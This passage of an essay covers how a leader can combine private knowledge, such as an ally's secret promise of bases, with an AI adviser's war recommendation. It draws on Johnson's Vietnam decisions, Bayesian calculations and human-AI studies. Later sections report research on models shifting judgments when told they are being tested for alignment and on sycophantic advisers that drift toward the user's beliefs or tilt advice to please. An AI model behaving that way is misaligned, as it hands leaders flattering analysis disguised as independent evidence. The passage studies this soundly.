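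Other historians think Johnson had more freedom than he believed. Fredrik Logevall argued in *Choosing War* (1999) that several leading Senate Democrats privately doubted the case for fighting. Johnson had heard some of these doubts himself. In a recorded phone call in May 1964, Richard Russell, the conservative chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, told him that Vietnam wasn't important at all. In the same call, Johnson suggested that Congress would impeach a president who ran out on it. In February 1965, Vice President Hubert Humphrey wrote to Johnson that, after the landslide, 1965 was the year when leaving would carry the least political risk. Johnson responded by shutting him out of Vietnam discussions for months. Richard Goodwin, one of Johnson's speechwriters, later wrote that the president's sense of being trapped came more from his own fears than from the facts.

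When *Diplomatic History* published Bator's argument in 2008, it printed seven replies alongside it.

Johnson's staff could have tested part of the claim that July by checking where his bills stood. Both chambers had already passed versions of Medicare (68–21 in the Senate and 313–115 in the House) and the Voting Rights Act (77–19 and 333–85). A retreat from Vietnam would have had to change many votes to stop either one, and Congress gave Medicare its final approval on the day of Johnson's announcement. But other important bills, including immigration reform and federal aid to universities, had not yet become law, and about a third of the Senate could block a bill by refusing to end debate. The staff also couldn't have determined from the existing votes how senators would behave after a communist victory in Saigon, which is probably why the historians still disagree.

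Johnson kept the war small to protect the Great Society but also, according to Literary Hub's *An Unwinnable War*, to avoid provoking China, which had sent 300,000 troops into Korea in 1950 and turned a nearly finished war into a long one. He might have limited the escalation even if Congress had done everything he wanted. In the end, the war harmed the programme he was trying to protect. According to The New Republic, he told the biographer Doris Kearns Goodwin that he had left "the woman I really loved—the Great Society" for the war.

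If Johnson had given an AI adviser his goal instead of the limit, the adviser could have looked for other ways to reach that goal. For example, it could have asked which decisions about Vietnam might wait until Congress adjourned in the autumn, and whether the South Vietnamese government would last that long.

### How a wrong claim could change the recommendation

A mistaken claim about domestic support matters because language models can give such support a lot of weight. In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) asked six models to score their support for a military intervention from 0 to 100. He set each of seven factors, including the probability of victory, domestic support, casualties and economic damage, to high or low. Each model scored all 128 resulting vignettes ten times. Because every combination appears equally often, the difference between the average scores with high and low domestic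 support shows how much that factor alone matters.

High domestic support raised the score by 14.3 points on average, slightly more than a high probability of victory did (12.6). None of the other five factors changed it by more than 6.4 points. The average score was only 19, so 14 points is a large effect, though the models differed greatly.

| Model | Points added by high domestic support | Points added by high probability of victory |
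|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 13.1 | 19.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.3 | 5.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.9 | 6.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22.7 | 20.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 34.1 | 20.5 |

The effect of domestic support also depended on the purpose of the war. GPT-5 gave almost every intervention a score near zero until Chupilkin added a sentence explaining its aim. High domestic support then added 12.0 points to the score for a humanitarian intervention and 8.3 for defending an ally. It made no clear difference in a contest between great powers, and it slightly lowered the score for removing a nuclear threat.

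In an earlier version of the experiment, Chupilkin gave GPT-4o mini figures for domestic support. Raising support from 25% to 65% added about 26 points. The conservative politicians in the early version of Broockman and Skovron's research misjudged public opinion by 20 points, half of that 40-point increase. Nobody has shown that half the increase would produce half the effect, or that leaders misjudge support for wars by as much. Still, an ordinary error about public opinion could plausibly change a close recommendation.

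Newer models seem to give domestic support less weight relative to other factors. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, ran a simpler version of the experiment, with five factors, on 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Domestic support came third, behind the probability of success and civilian casualties, with about half the effect of success. When he added a sentence telling the models they were being tested for alignment with human values, the standardised effect of domestic support halved. A leader's staff therefore can't assume that their own AI adviser gives domestic support the weight found in either experiment.

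Neither experiment shows how far a leader's own remark about domestic support would move an AI adviser. In the newer one, Chupilkin cast the model as the leader of a country and presented domestic support as an analysts' forecast. The earlier one also attributed it to analysts. The effect of a leader's remark also depends on how readily the model accepts what its user tells it.

An adviser is right to consider domestic support, since a government that loses its majority in the middle of a war may have to stop fighting. But the adviser risks counting this twice, because the chance of success in a real briefing may already allow for parliament cutting off the money.

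The leader can reduce that risk by saying who will do what, and when. Her whip can check a claim like "The Farmers' Party will leave the coalition if troops go before the budget vote on the 14th." The adviser can also respond to it by asking whether the troops could go on the 15th.

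## Working out how far the knowledge should change the recommendation

When a leader's staff have checked her private knowledge and believe it, they still have to work out whether it is strong enough to change the AI adviser's recommendation. Suppose a prime minister is considering a naval operation that depends on an ally's bases. Her AI adviser puts the chance that the ally will open them at 40%, and recommends against the operation because it is worth launching only if that chance is above 60%. The adviser doesn't know that the ally's prime minister has privately promised her the bases. She needs to work out whether his promise raises the chance above 60%.

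### Where the 60% comes from

The 60% is a break-even probability, the probability at which two courses of action are equally good. It depends on what she would gain if the operation went well and what she would lose if it went badly, both compared with keeping the ships at home. Suppose that launching is worth 40 points if the bases open and costs 60 points if they stay closed. If *p* is the probability that they open, the average value of launching is

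40*p* − 60(1 − *p*)

This is zero when *p* is 60 ÷ (40 + 60), or 60%. In general,

break-even probability = loss ÷ (gain + loss)

Only the ratio of the loss to the gain affects the result, so the size of a point doesn't matter. A leader who finds points artificial can instead ask how many successes would make up for how many failures. Here three successes gain the 120 points that two failures lose, so she needs to expect at least three successes in every five attempts.

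Doctors face the same kind of choice. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), a paper on radiologists, assumes that a doctor recommends treatment when the odds of disease exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a missed case. For the prime minister, a false alarm means sending out a fleet that has no port to use, and a missed case means calling off the operation when the bases would have opened.

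The gains and losses reflect what the leader cares about, so she should supply them herself or at least check the ones her adviser assumed. If she put the loss from a failed launch at only 20 points, the break-even probability would drop to 33%, and the adviser's estimate of 40% would justify launching. She would then be disagreeing with the adviser about goals and could make her case without relying on the promise. If the promise has to stay secret, she can still ask the adviser for its break-even figure.

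The wording of the promise can also change the gain. If the ally has agreed to refuel her ships but not to let armed aircraft take off, success might be worth 25 points instead of 40. The break-even probability would then rise to 71%, so the promise would have to be stronger evidence to justify the same operation.

The formula compares only two options. If the ships could wait a day's sail from the port and turn back with little loss, a broken promise would do less damage. The staff should work out a separate break-even probability for that plan.

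### How much the promise should raise the estimate

The calculation is easiest in odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A 40% chance is odds of 40 to 60, or 0.67, and a 60% chance is odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. The effect of new evidence on the odds depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. By Bayes' rule,

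new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

To raise the odds from 0.67 to 1.5, the promise needs a likelihood ratio of at least 2.25.

Suppose 90% of allies who will open their bases give a promise like this beforehand, and 60% of unwilling allies do too (the false-promise rate). The promise's actual likelihood ratio is then 90 ÷ 60, or 1.5.

The adviser's 40% estimate means that in 100 crises like this one, the ally would open the bases in 40 and keep them closed in 60. The leader would hear a promise in 36 of the 40 (90%) and in 36 of the 60 (60%). She would therefore hear 72 promises, and the ally would keep half of them. The promise raises the estimate from 40% to 50%, which is still below the break-even probability, so she should follow the adviser's recommendation.

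If only 30% of the unwilling allies would make such a promise, she would hear 18 false promises instead of 36. The ally would keep 36 of the 54 promises, or 67%. The likelihood ratio would then be 3, and the recommendation would change.

The false-promise rate matters more here than the 90%, though a leader who has just put down the phone will naturally think about how likely a friendly ally was to say yes. Even if every willing ally gave a promise, the likelihood ratio would reach 2.25 only if fewer than about 44% of unwilling allies gave one too. With the more realistic 90%, the limit is 40%. Her staff can therefore begin by asking whether four in ten allies who meant to refuse would have said the same thing on the phone.

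### Checking that the promise is news to the adviser

The calculation assumes that the adviser's 40% doesn't already reflect the promise, but the adviser may have guessed that there was one. Perhaps the ally moved troops to guard the port last week, or his defence minister said publicly that old friends can count on his country. If the adviser raised its estimate because such signs suggested a private deal, the leader would be double counting by applying the promise's full ratio of 3.

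Logarithms make it easier to remove the part of the evidence the adviser has already used, because multiplying the odds by a likelihood ratio is the same as adding their logarithms. The natural logarithm of 3 is about 1.10. If half of that evidence is already in the adviser's estimate, 0.55 remains, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.73 (the square root of 3). The odds rise from 0.67 to 1.15 and the estimate to about 54%, which is below 60%, so the recommendation stands.

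In this version of the case, the adviser would have given a 28% chance without the troop movements and the speech. Those signs raised it to 40%, and confirming the promise raises it to 54%. A smaller overlap would also keep the ships at home, because a ratio of 3 is not much more than the 2.25 she needs. If the adviser has already used more than about a quarter of the evidence, the rest is too weak to raise the chance to 60%.

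Nobody can measure the share directly, but the staff can get a rough idea of it by asking the adviser, before telling it anything, how likely it is that the ally has privately promised the bases. They should include this among several similar questions, such as whether the ally has refused or has asked for something in return, so that the question doesn't give the answer away.

The reply limits how far the promise can move the estimate. If the adviser is consistent, its 40% is an average of the estimate it would give if it knew there was a promise and the estimate it would give if it knew there was none, weighted by how likely it thinks each case is. Suppose it thinks a promise is 80% likely. Confirming the promise could then raise its estimate to at most 50% (40 ÷ 80), even if it was certain the bases would stay closed without one. Confirmation could raise the estimate above 60% only if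 the adviser had thought a promise less than two-thirds likely.

With the rates of 90% and 30%, the leader hears a promise in 54 of the 100 imagined crises, so an adviser that has seen no sign of a promise should think there is a 54% chance of one. If it has already used half the evidence, its answer should be about 72%, assuming that the signs affected its estimate only by making a promise seem more likely. An answer far below 54% suggests that the adviser thinks allies make such promises less often than the staff think, and the staff should ask it why.

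Language models do not always give consistent probabilities, so the staff should ask more than once and vary the wording. If the answers range from 40% to 80%, the staff learn little from them except that this adviser's figures are rough.

The leader can also double count her own evidence. Suppose the promise has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, which raises the estimate to 50%, and then the ally's ambassador repeats it. If the ambassador has formed his own view of what his government will do, and that view is as informative as the promise, the two ratios multiply to 2.25 and the estimate just reaches 60%. If he is repeating what his prime minister told him to say, he adds no new evidence and the estimate stays at about 50%.

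A medical example shows how large this difference can be. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) describes an imagined disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't. After one flag, a patient has a 6.5% chance of having the disease. After two flags based on independent evidence, the chance is 83.1%. But if the AI system had copied the doctor's conclusion, the chance after two flags would still be 6.5%.

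### How people combine advice with what they know

People who have both an algorithm's prediction and some information of their own tend to average the two. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, asked people in an online experiment to predict demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. Participants sometimes had useful information that the algorithm lacked. The sensible approach would have been to depart from the algorithm when they had such information and otherwise to follow it. Instead, they leaned towards giving their own prediction about the same weight every time:

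final prediction = *w* × own prediction + (1 − *w*) × algorithm's prediction

They therefore followed the algorithm too closely when they knew something valuable and not closely enough when they didn't. This increased their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

The prime minister could easily do the same. Suppose that after the call she feels 90% sure that the ally will open the bases, and she averages this with the adviser's 40%. She gets 65% and launches. She would have reached the same 65% if the ally had promised nothing and her confidence had come from a good dinner together. The average can also be too low. If the ally's parliament had just voted in secret session to open the bases, and the first of her ships had already docked, the right figure might be 98%, but averaging would give 69%.

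When two people make separate, error-prone guesses from similar information, the average is often better than either guess, because some of their errors cancel. Averaging therefore suits a leader who disagrees with her adviser only about how to read the public evidence. But a fixed average can't reflect how much a particular private fact should change the estimate, and her own 90% probably already includes the treaty, the history and the newspaper reports that the adviser used.

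Balakrishnan and colleagues tested two remedies. In one experiment, they showed participants which inputs the algorithm used, though not how it combined them, and prediction error fell by 25%. In another, they steered participants away from averaging and towards using only their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm, and error fell by 34%. The participants were predicting product demand, where much less is at stake than in a war, so the percentages may not apply to cabinet decisions. The calculation above follows the second remedy, starting from the adviser's 40% and changing it only to account for the promise.

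A language model's inputs are harder to list than a sales algorithm's. The staff know which documents they gave it, but not everything it learned in training. They can ask it which evidence it relied on, although its explanation may leave out something that influenced the answer.

Experts make similar mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays, with or without an AI system's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history, which the system did not have. The system was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five chest specialists, since most of the conditions being assessed have no definitive test.

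Clinical history, which the AI system lacked, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%. The system's predictions did not significantly reduce their average error, whether or not the radiologists also had the history. These results are less encouraging than Angelova and colleagues' 2023 account of the experiment.

To explain the result, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to each source, using an equation that in simplified form is

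log of final odds = *b* × (log of the AI evidence's likelihood ratio) + *d* × (log of the radiologist's own odds)

Someone who combined the evidence correctly would have *b* and *d* both equal to 1. The estimates were 0.26 for the AI evidence and 0.88 for the radiologists' own view. With a weight of 0.26, AI evidence that should have multiplied the odds by 10 multiplied them by only about 1.8.

The radiologists also ignored the overlap between their evidence and the AI system's. Suppose a radiologist notices a shadow on an X-ray and thinks disease is 60% likely. The system gives 30%, and the disease appears in 10% of such patients. She may reason that 30% is well above the usual 10% and become more confident. But the system's 30% already takes the same shadow into account, and it is lower than her estimate, which is a reason to become less confident. The data fit this explanation. When the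 system's prediction was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists raised their estimates on average, although the best use of both sources would have lowered them. The predictions made their assessments worse when they were uncertain, and improved them when they strongly indicated that a condition was absent.

A prime minister who sees the adviser's 40% estimate could make the same mistake. If she knows that allies open their bases less than 40% of the time, she may take the estimate as further support for her view that this ally will open its bases. But if the adviser has read the same embassy reports that made her hopeful, its estimate is a reason to be less hopeful.

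More proof of the adviser's accuracy may not stop a leader from giving its advice too little weight. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), a study of fact-checking, found that people gave AI predictions too little weight more because they were overconfident in their own information than because they distrusted the AI. If leaders are similar, her staff would do better to ask how often friendly foreign leaders have told her things that turned out to be false.

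Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go either to the AI system alone or to a radiologist alone. A government can't divide its decisions about war that way, and the adviser alone would not know about the promise. But the leader can report exactly what she heard, and someone else can estimate the rates and do the multiplication.

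### When the adviser's help does harm

Amin and colleagues use a mathematical model to work out when advice helps someone who ignores the overlap between her own information and the adviser's. In the model, many small clues bear on the truth. The person has seen some of them, the AI system has seen others, and both have seen some. The overlap is the share of the system's clues that the person already has. She understands how reliable her own information and the system's are, but combines the two as if they had no clues in common.

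If the overlap is below one half, the system's advice always improves her decisions on average, however weak the system is. Above one half, a weak system makes them worse, because the harm from counting shared clues twice is greater than the benefit of the new ones. The advice then helps only if

AI precision > (prior precision + human precision) × (2 × overlap − 1)

Precision here means how closely a source's estimates cluster around the truth, and prior precision is the same measure for what everybody knew at the start. If the human and prior precisions are equal and the overlap is two-thirds, the system's advice helps the person only if the system is at least two-thirds as precise as she is. If it is more than about 1.1 times as precise as she is, she would do better to let it decide than to combine its advice with her own view. With an overlap above three-quarters, combining the two is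 never the best choice.

Amin and colleagues don't test this theory on real decisions. It also fits a leader's general sense of a crisis much better than it fits a decisive secret. The model assumes that information is spread across many clues and that none of them dominates, so it has no equivalent of Meehl's broken leg. A prime minister who has spent a week reading the same cables as her AI adviser probably has information that overlaps heavily with the adviser's, and she should be wary of mixing her overall impression with its forecast, though her one private phone call might still matter more than everything she has read.

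The model also treats the overlap as fixed, but she can reduce the harm it does by adding only the promise to the calculation, not her general impression.

### When nobody knows the rates

One objection is that nobody knows how often unwilling allies make false promises. The 90%, 60% and 30% above are invented, and even a careful list of past requests for bases would give only rough estimates. A calculation based on guesses may look more scientific than it is, and a leader who wants to launch can choose whichever rates support her.

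But a leader who skips the calculation is still making an assumption about the rates. If she accepts the adviser's 40% and the 60% break-even and then launches because of the promise, she is assuming that fewer than 44% of unwilling allies would have made it. If she states that figure, her foreign minister can challenge it by citing several unwilling allies he has known who would have made the same promise.

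The staff can also use a plausible range for each rate instead of an exact figure, and check whether the recommendation changes anywhere within those ranges. The table gives the chance that the ally will open the bases after a promise, starting from the adviser's estimate of 40% and assuming that the promise is entirely new to the adviser.

| Willing allies who promise | 20% of unwilling allies promise | 30% promise | 40% promise | 50% promise | 60% promise |
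|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **70%** | 70% | 61% | 54% | 48% | 44% |
| **80%** | 73% | 64% | 57% | 52% | 47% |
| **90%** | 75% | 67% | 60% | 55% | 50% |

If the staff agree that no more than 30% of unwilling allies would make such a promise, every estimate is above 60% and they can stop arguing about how many willing allies would. If they agree that at least half of unwilling allies would, every estimate is below 60% and she should not launch. The share of willing allies who would promise affects the answer only if the share of unwilling allies who would is between about 30% and 40%.

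Sometimes the range is too wide to settle the matter. Suppose that 90% of willing allies promise, but the staff think the rate for unwilling allies is equally likely to be 20% or 60%. They should average those two rates to get 40% and then do the calculation, which gives exactly 60%. If they instead averaged the two final estimates, 75% and 50%, they would get 62.5% and wrongly conclude that launching was slightly better.

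The adviser's starting figure needs a range too. A promise with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises an estimate of 40% to 67%, but it raises an estimate of 30% only to 56%. If the adviser gives 30% one day and 40% the next without any news, the staff should not treat the promise as decisive.

Small errors near the break-even probability matter less than they seem to. With a gain of 40 points and a loss of 60, launching at a 62% chance gains 2 points on average, and launching at 58% loses 2. Either choice is reasonable at those odds, even though the operation itself will end in a large gain or loss. Launching when the true chance is 40% loses 20 points on average, so the staff should spend their time on assumptions that, if wrong, could lead to an average loss that large.

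They can also work out how strong further evidence would have to be. If the promise has raised the estimate to 50%, she needs evidence with a likelihood ratio above 1.5 before she launches. She might ask the ally to let her liaison officers into the port this week. If the staff think 80% of willing allies would agree after making such a promise, and 40% of unwilling ones, his agreement would have a likelihood ratio of 2 and raise the estimate to 67%. If they think 70% of unwilling allies would also agree, the ratio would be only about 1.14, too low to justify launching.

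Two or three people who were not on the call should separately write down their ranges for the rates before anyone works out what the ranges imply, so that the leader's hopes don't influence the estimates. They should base their ranges on the ally's exact words, since the false-promise rate will be higher for a vague promise than for a specific one.

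## Giving the knowledge to the AI adviser

The staff can do this calculation on paper without telling the adviser about the promise. If the chance comes out above 60%, the prime minister can veto the adviser's recommendation and launch. But her veto changes only the final choice. The adviser wrote the rest of its plan expecting the bases to stay closed, so the fleet might sail with tankers it doesn't need and arrive on the 6th, four days earlier than the ally has agreed to let it in.

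If she tells the adviser about the promise instead, it can rework the whole plan. It might move the sailing date, pick a second port in case the ally backs out, and suggest what to ask him for next. It may also have information that makes the promise less reliable, which she won't see if she simply overrules it. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) proposes using human judgement to separate cases that look the same to an algorithm. Unless someone tells the adviser about the promise, this crisis will look like many others in which a friendly government said little in public.

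A veto has the advantage of not affecting the adviser's forecast. Telling the adviser about the promise could skew the forecast, because language models can adjust too much to what a user tells them. The staff should therefore save the forecast and plan made before the adviser heard about the promise, so that they can see what the promise changed.

If the leader is free to disclose the promise, her staff can enter it in four ways, which differ mainly in who decides how much it should count.

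| Method | What the staff enter | Who decides how much the promise counts |
|---|---|---|
| **Fact and source** | "On 2 June the ally's prime minister said by phone that our ships could refuel from the 10th. An official took notes." | The adviser |
| **Judged reliability** | "We have evidence that is three times as likely if the bases will open as if they won't." | The staff |
| **Stated assumption** | "Assume the bases open on the 10th. What should we do?" | The leader, afterwards |
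| **Exchange of estimates** | "We think the chance is 62%. What do you think now?" | Both sides, in turns |

### Stating the fact and its source

The simplest method is for the leader to tell the adviser what the ally said, who heard it and what the ally might gain by saying it. Saying only that "the ally is on board" is much less useful, because it gives the adviser the leader's conclusion without the evidence behind it.

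How the staff describe a source can matter as much as what the source said. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly, added a sentence supporting a wrong answer, and varied the source to which they attributed it. The models abandoned the right answer far more often when the sentence was attributed to an apparently credible outside source, such as an expert or a reference work, than when it was presented as the user's own belief. The models also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of past accuracy.

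A good adviser should behave this way if the descriptions are true, but the models had no evidence for them beyond the prompt. They were especially ready to follow an answer from a lookup tool, and most moved nearly as far when the user merely reported that the tool had returned it. *SWAY* (2026), a paper on measuring sycophancy, reports that Fanous and colleagues found something similar in 2025. When they disputed models' answers to factual and medical questions, the rebuttals that cited a source were the most effective.

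The adviser will probably raise its estimate more if the staff write that "a highly reliable source confirms" the ally's promise than if they write that the prime minister heard it on the phone, although the evidence is the same. The staff should leave out the adjectives and give the ally's record, for example that he has made four private promises since 2021 and kept three.

### Letting people judge the evidence and a formula combine it

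The staff can also judge how strong the promise is and give the adviser only that judgement. The classic argument for instead having people report the details and a formula combine them comes from Hillel Einhorn's 1972 paper "Expert Measurement and Mechanical Combination". Three pathologists examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. They rated nine features of each biopsy and then the overall severity of the disease. Their severity ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined their ratings of the separate features did predict survival. The pathologists had noticed useful features but could not combine them into a useful overall rating. A leader may likewise be the best person to report whether the ally hesitated or named a date, but a poor judge of how strong those details make the promise.

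*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* (Ibrahim, Kim and Tong, 2021) found that asking people how far an algorithm should adjust its forecast for information only they had led to more accurate predictions than asking for their own forecast. This held in theory and in experiments with students and online workers.

The reason is that people handle evidence inconsistently. If the staff ask the prime minister for a forecast, her answer will also depend on how she reads the public evidence that day. She might say 65% on Monday and 80% on Tuesday without any news. Asking only how much the promise should add removes most of that variation. The benefit shrinks when people are also erratic about their private information, and disappears for someone who is perfectly consistent. For probabilities, she should give the adjustment as a likelihood ratio instead of a number of points. A ratio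 of 3 raises 40% by 27 points, but adding 27 points to 80% would give more than 100%.

The CIA tried this approach on strategic warning around 1970. *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, a paper Zlotnick gave in June 1970, describes trials he took part in as a CIA analyst. The analysts set starting odds, for example of imminent war against no imminent war, and then judged only the likelihood ratio of each new report. A machine used Bayes' rule to update the odds after each report. Zlotnick thought this would free analysts from defending conclusions they had already put on record. He also cited psychologists who had found that people are generally better at judging one piece of evidence than at drawing a conclusion from all of it.

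The trials revealed several problems that would also affect a leader's private promise. One is that evidence can become outdated. Zlotnick's example is the Soviet Union's public assurance in the summer of 1962 that its military aid to Cuba was defensive. Even an analyst who trusted Moscow could not treat the assurance as permanent, because governments change their minds. The staff might give an ally's promise a ratio of 3 in May but only 2 in June, after the ally has replaced his defence minister. That would lower the chance of open bases from 67% to 57%, so the staff need to judge the promise again just before the decision.

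Some evidence influences events as well as revealing them. When Kennedy warned publicly in 1962 against putting missiles in Cuba, he meant to make missiles there less likely. An analyst who applied the formula mechanically would have raised the odds of missiles, because Kennedy was more likely to give the warning if they were on their way. Zlotnick suggested that for evidence like this, analysts should imagine even odds and estimate how the evidence would change them. Suppose the prime minister has offered the ally a loan in return for the bases. If her staff think the offer would turn even odds into 60 to 40, they should enter a ratio of 1.5.

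The meaning of a report can also depend on what came before it. When a large country has already threatened its small neighbour for weeks, troops at the border no longer help much to tell an invasion from a bluff, since a government that is bluffing would send them too. Similarly, an ally who won't open his bases may be planning to refuse openly or to play along until the last day. Suppose 5% of those who plan to refuse openly would first promise in private to open their bases, against 80% of those who are playing along. If the two kinds are equally common, about 43% of unwilling allies would promise. But once the ally has praised the operation in public, he is very unlikely to be planning an open refusal. The chance that he would promise even if unwilling is then close to 80%, so his promise hardly helps to tell whether he is willing.

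Zlotnick thought the hardest problem was deciding whether a report was true, because analysts judge that partly by what they already believe. Those who thought Moscow would never be foolish enough to put missiles in Cuba tended to doubt the refugees who reported seeing them. For the same reason, an official who has argued for the naval operation for months is a poor choice to rate the ally's promise.

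Zlotnick gives no figures on whether the method made warnings more accurate. He says only that the results were interesting enough to justify more tests, and that tests on current events are slow because the sudden changes that matter are rare. *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, a later account of the CIA's work with the method, describes a study of the Middle East as less satisfying and less impressive than two others. The trials are therefore more useful as a guide to what goes wrong than as evidence that the method works.

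### Planning under an assumption

A leader can also ask the adviser to assume that the bases will open, which avoids the question of how believable the promise is. The answer to "Should we launch?" is then obvious, since launching is worth 40 points if the bases open. The adviser is more useful if the staff ask what it would do differently under that assumption, and then ask for a second plan that assumes the bases stay closed.

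Any step that appears in both plans can start straight away. If both need a hospital ship in the area by the 8th, it can sail before anyone knows whether the ally is sincere. The steps that appear in only one plan show what depends on the promise and how late the leader can leave the decision. A third plan, which assumes that the bases open on the 10th and close again a week later, is also worth trying because a promise may fail after the fleet arrives.

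Nobody seems to have tested whether leaders make better decisions this way. Chupilkin's experiments show that models' support for an intervention changes with the conditions in the prompt, though the size of the change varies widely between models. The bigger risk is probably that people will drop the assumption as they pass the plan along. A plan that begins "assuming the bases open" can go through three offices and reach the cabinet without its first line, so the assumption should be in the document's title and next to every conclusion that depends on it.

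### Exchanging estimates until they agree

If neither side wants to explain its reasons, the two can take turns announcing estimates. The idea comes from Robert Aumann's 1976 agreement theorem, which concerns two rational people who start from the same beliefs and then learn different things. If their estimates are common knowledge (both know them, both know that the other knows them, and so on), the estimates must be equal. Later theorists showed how such people can reach agreement by repeatedly telling each other their estimates.

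Suppose the adviser has read an obscure law, unknown to the leader, that lets the ally's parliament close the port to foreign warships. The adviser doesn't know about the prime minister's promise. The law makes such a promise less informative, because a prime minister who expects parliament to refuse can promise freely and blame parliament later. Imagine 200 crises, 100 with such a law and 100 without. In each group, 40 allies open their bases and 60 don't, so the adviser initially puts the chance of access at 40% whether or not there is such a law.

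| After a private promise | With the law | Without the law |
|---|---|---|
| Bases open | 36 | 36 |
| Bases stay closed | 36 | 9 |
| Chance that they open | 50% | 80% |

The exchange then goes as follows:

1. The adviser announces 40%. It would say this with or without the law, so the leader learns nothing about the law.
2. The leader has heard a promise but doesn't know which column she is in. Of the 117 promises in the table, 72 end in open bases, so she announces 62%. If she had heard no promise, she would have announced about 10%.
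3. The adviser concludes from the 62% that she has had good news. Because it knows about the law, it announces 50%.
4. The leader sees that the adviser's estimate has risen only to 50%. Without the law it would have risen to 80%, so she concludes that the adviser knows of an obstacle, and she accepts 50%.

On her own she would have launched at 62%, but because of the exchange she keeps her ships at home. Neither side mentioned the promise or the law. But in an example this simple, the adviser could work out from the 62% that there had been a promise.

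If she had told the adviser about the promise and asked what could stop the ally from keeping it, the adviser could have named the law. She could then have asked the ally to get parliament's consent. Instead, she learned from the exchange only that some obstacle existed, and had no idea how to remove it.

The exchange works only because both sides know the whole table, so they start from the same beliefs about how often each combination occurs. This assumption is called a common prior. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) notes that both Aumann's theorem and a later version by Scott Aaronson depend on it. The two sides must also calculate correctly, report honestly and trust each other to do the same. A prime minister and a language model are unlikely to share a prior, and neither does Bayesian calculations reliably.

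Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, replace these assumptions with a requirement about accuracy. Each side must be calibrated, which means that the events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. This must still hold when someone sorts its estimates by what the other side had just announced. Whenever the leader says 62% and the adviser answers 50%, for instance, the bases should open about half the time. If both sides meet this condition over a long series of cases, they will come within a distance ε of each other in all but a fraction δ of the cases, after at most

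1 ÷ (ε²δ)

rounds. To come within 10 percentage points in nine cases out of ten, they would need at most 1,000 rounds. This is an upper limit and a real conversation could be far shorter, but it is little comfort to a cabinet that meets tonight. In another version, each side announces only the action it prefers. They agree when each thinks the other's choice is nearly as good as its own, and the limit drops to 1 ÷ (εδ), or 100 rounds for the same values of ε and δ.

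*Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) presents protocols that let two sides predict more accurately than either could alone, while sharing only their predictions.

These guarantees suit a hospital, where a doctor and a diagnostic model see thousands of patients and learn what happened to them. A prime minister faces too few crises to show that she is calibrated in this way. Collina and colleagues' 2024 paper also covers a single conversation, but only when both parties are ideal reasoners with a common prior.

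Language models don't do well at exchanging estimates with each other either. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which two AI agents each saw half the squares of a small maze and took turns sending messages about the next move. With three of the four OpenAI models tested, exchanging probabilities worked no better than exchanging moves, and with the fourth it helped only a little, even though a probability also shows how strongly the sender prefers a move.

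Shi and colleagues then trained a small program on 100 mazes to correct the agents' probabilities, and the success rate at least doubled. With GPT-5.4-nano, much of this gain could have come from the program learning that the right move was almost never up or left. A government would have too few past crises to train such a program.

They also describe how an agent might be drawn towards the last estimate it heard:

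reported estimate = 50% + *c* × (own estimate − 50%) + λ × (other side's last estimate − 50%)

Here *c* measures over- or underconfidence, and λ measures the pull of the other side's view. In the port law example, an adviser with *c* = 1 and λ = 0.5 would report 56% at step 3 instead of 50%, because the leader had just said 62%. She would then find it harder to work out what the adviser knew.

In another test, agents that could send each other their full reasoning solved almost no mazes. Yet GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% of the mazes when it saw all the squares itself. Solving a maze is very different from handling a naval crisis, but the result suggests that leaders should give the adviser their private information directly, in a short and clear form, when secrecy allows.

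### When the adviser returns the leader's own belief

An adviser that drifts towards whatever its user last said is sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with the user more than the evidence supports. This is dangerous for a leader because the agreement can look like independent analysis. Suppose she tells the adviser that the ally will open the bases. It writes three pages on why his interests and his coalition make that likely, and she shows them to her ministers. They think they have heard from two sources, but the pages only elaborate on what she already believed.

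Yarhi-Milo warned of this danger in TIME. Her article is an opinion piece, so the evidence has to come from theory and from experiments on other kinds of users.

*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, models an AI that has more information than the person it advises. The AI's objective includes both accuracy and its estimate of that person's welfare, so it tilts its advice towards what she would like to believe. If she doesn't realise this, she mistakes the tilt for information.

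A leader who does realise it can correct for only part of the problem. If the adviser always added 10 points to please her, she could subtract them. But the AI in the model also makes its advice less responsive to the facts. In an extreme case, an adviser might say 50% whether the evidence pointed to 30% or 60%, and she couldn't work out which it was. Egorov and Sonin find that a more sophisticated user can make the AI's messages worse, although she interprets them better. Better-informed users get more informative advice with less tilt.

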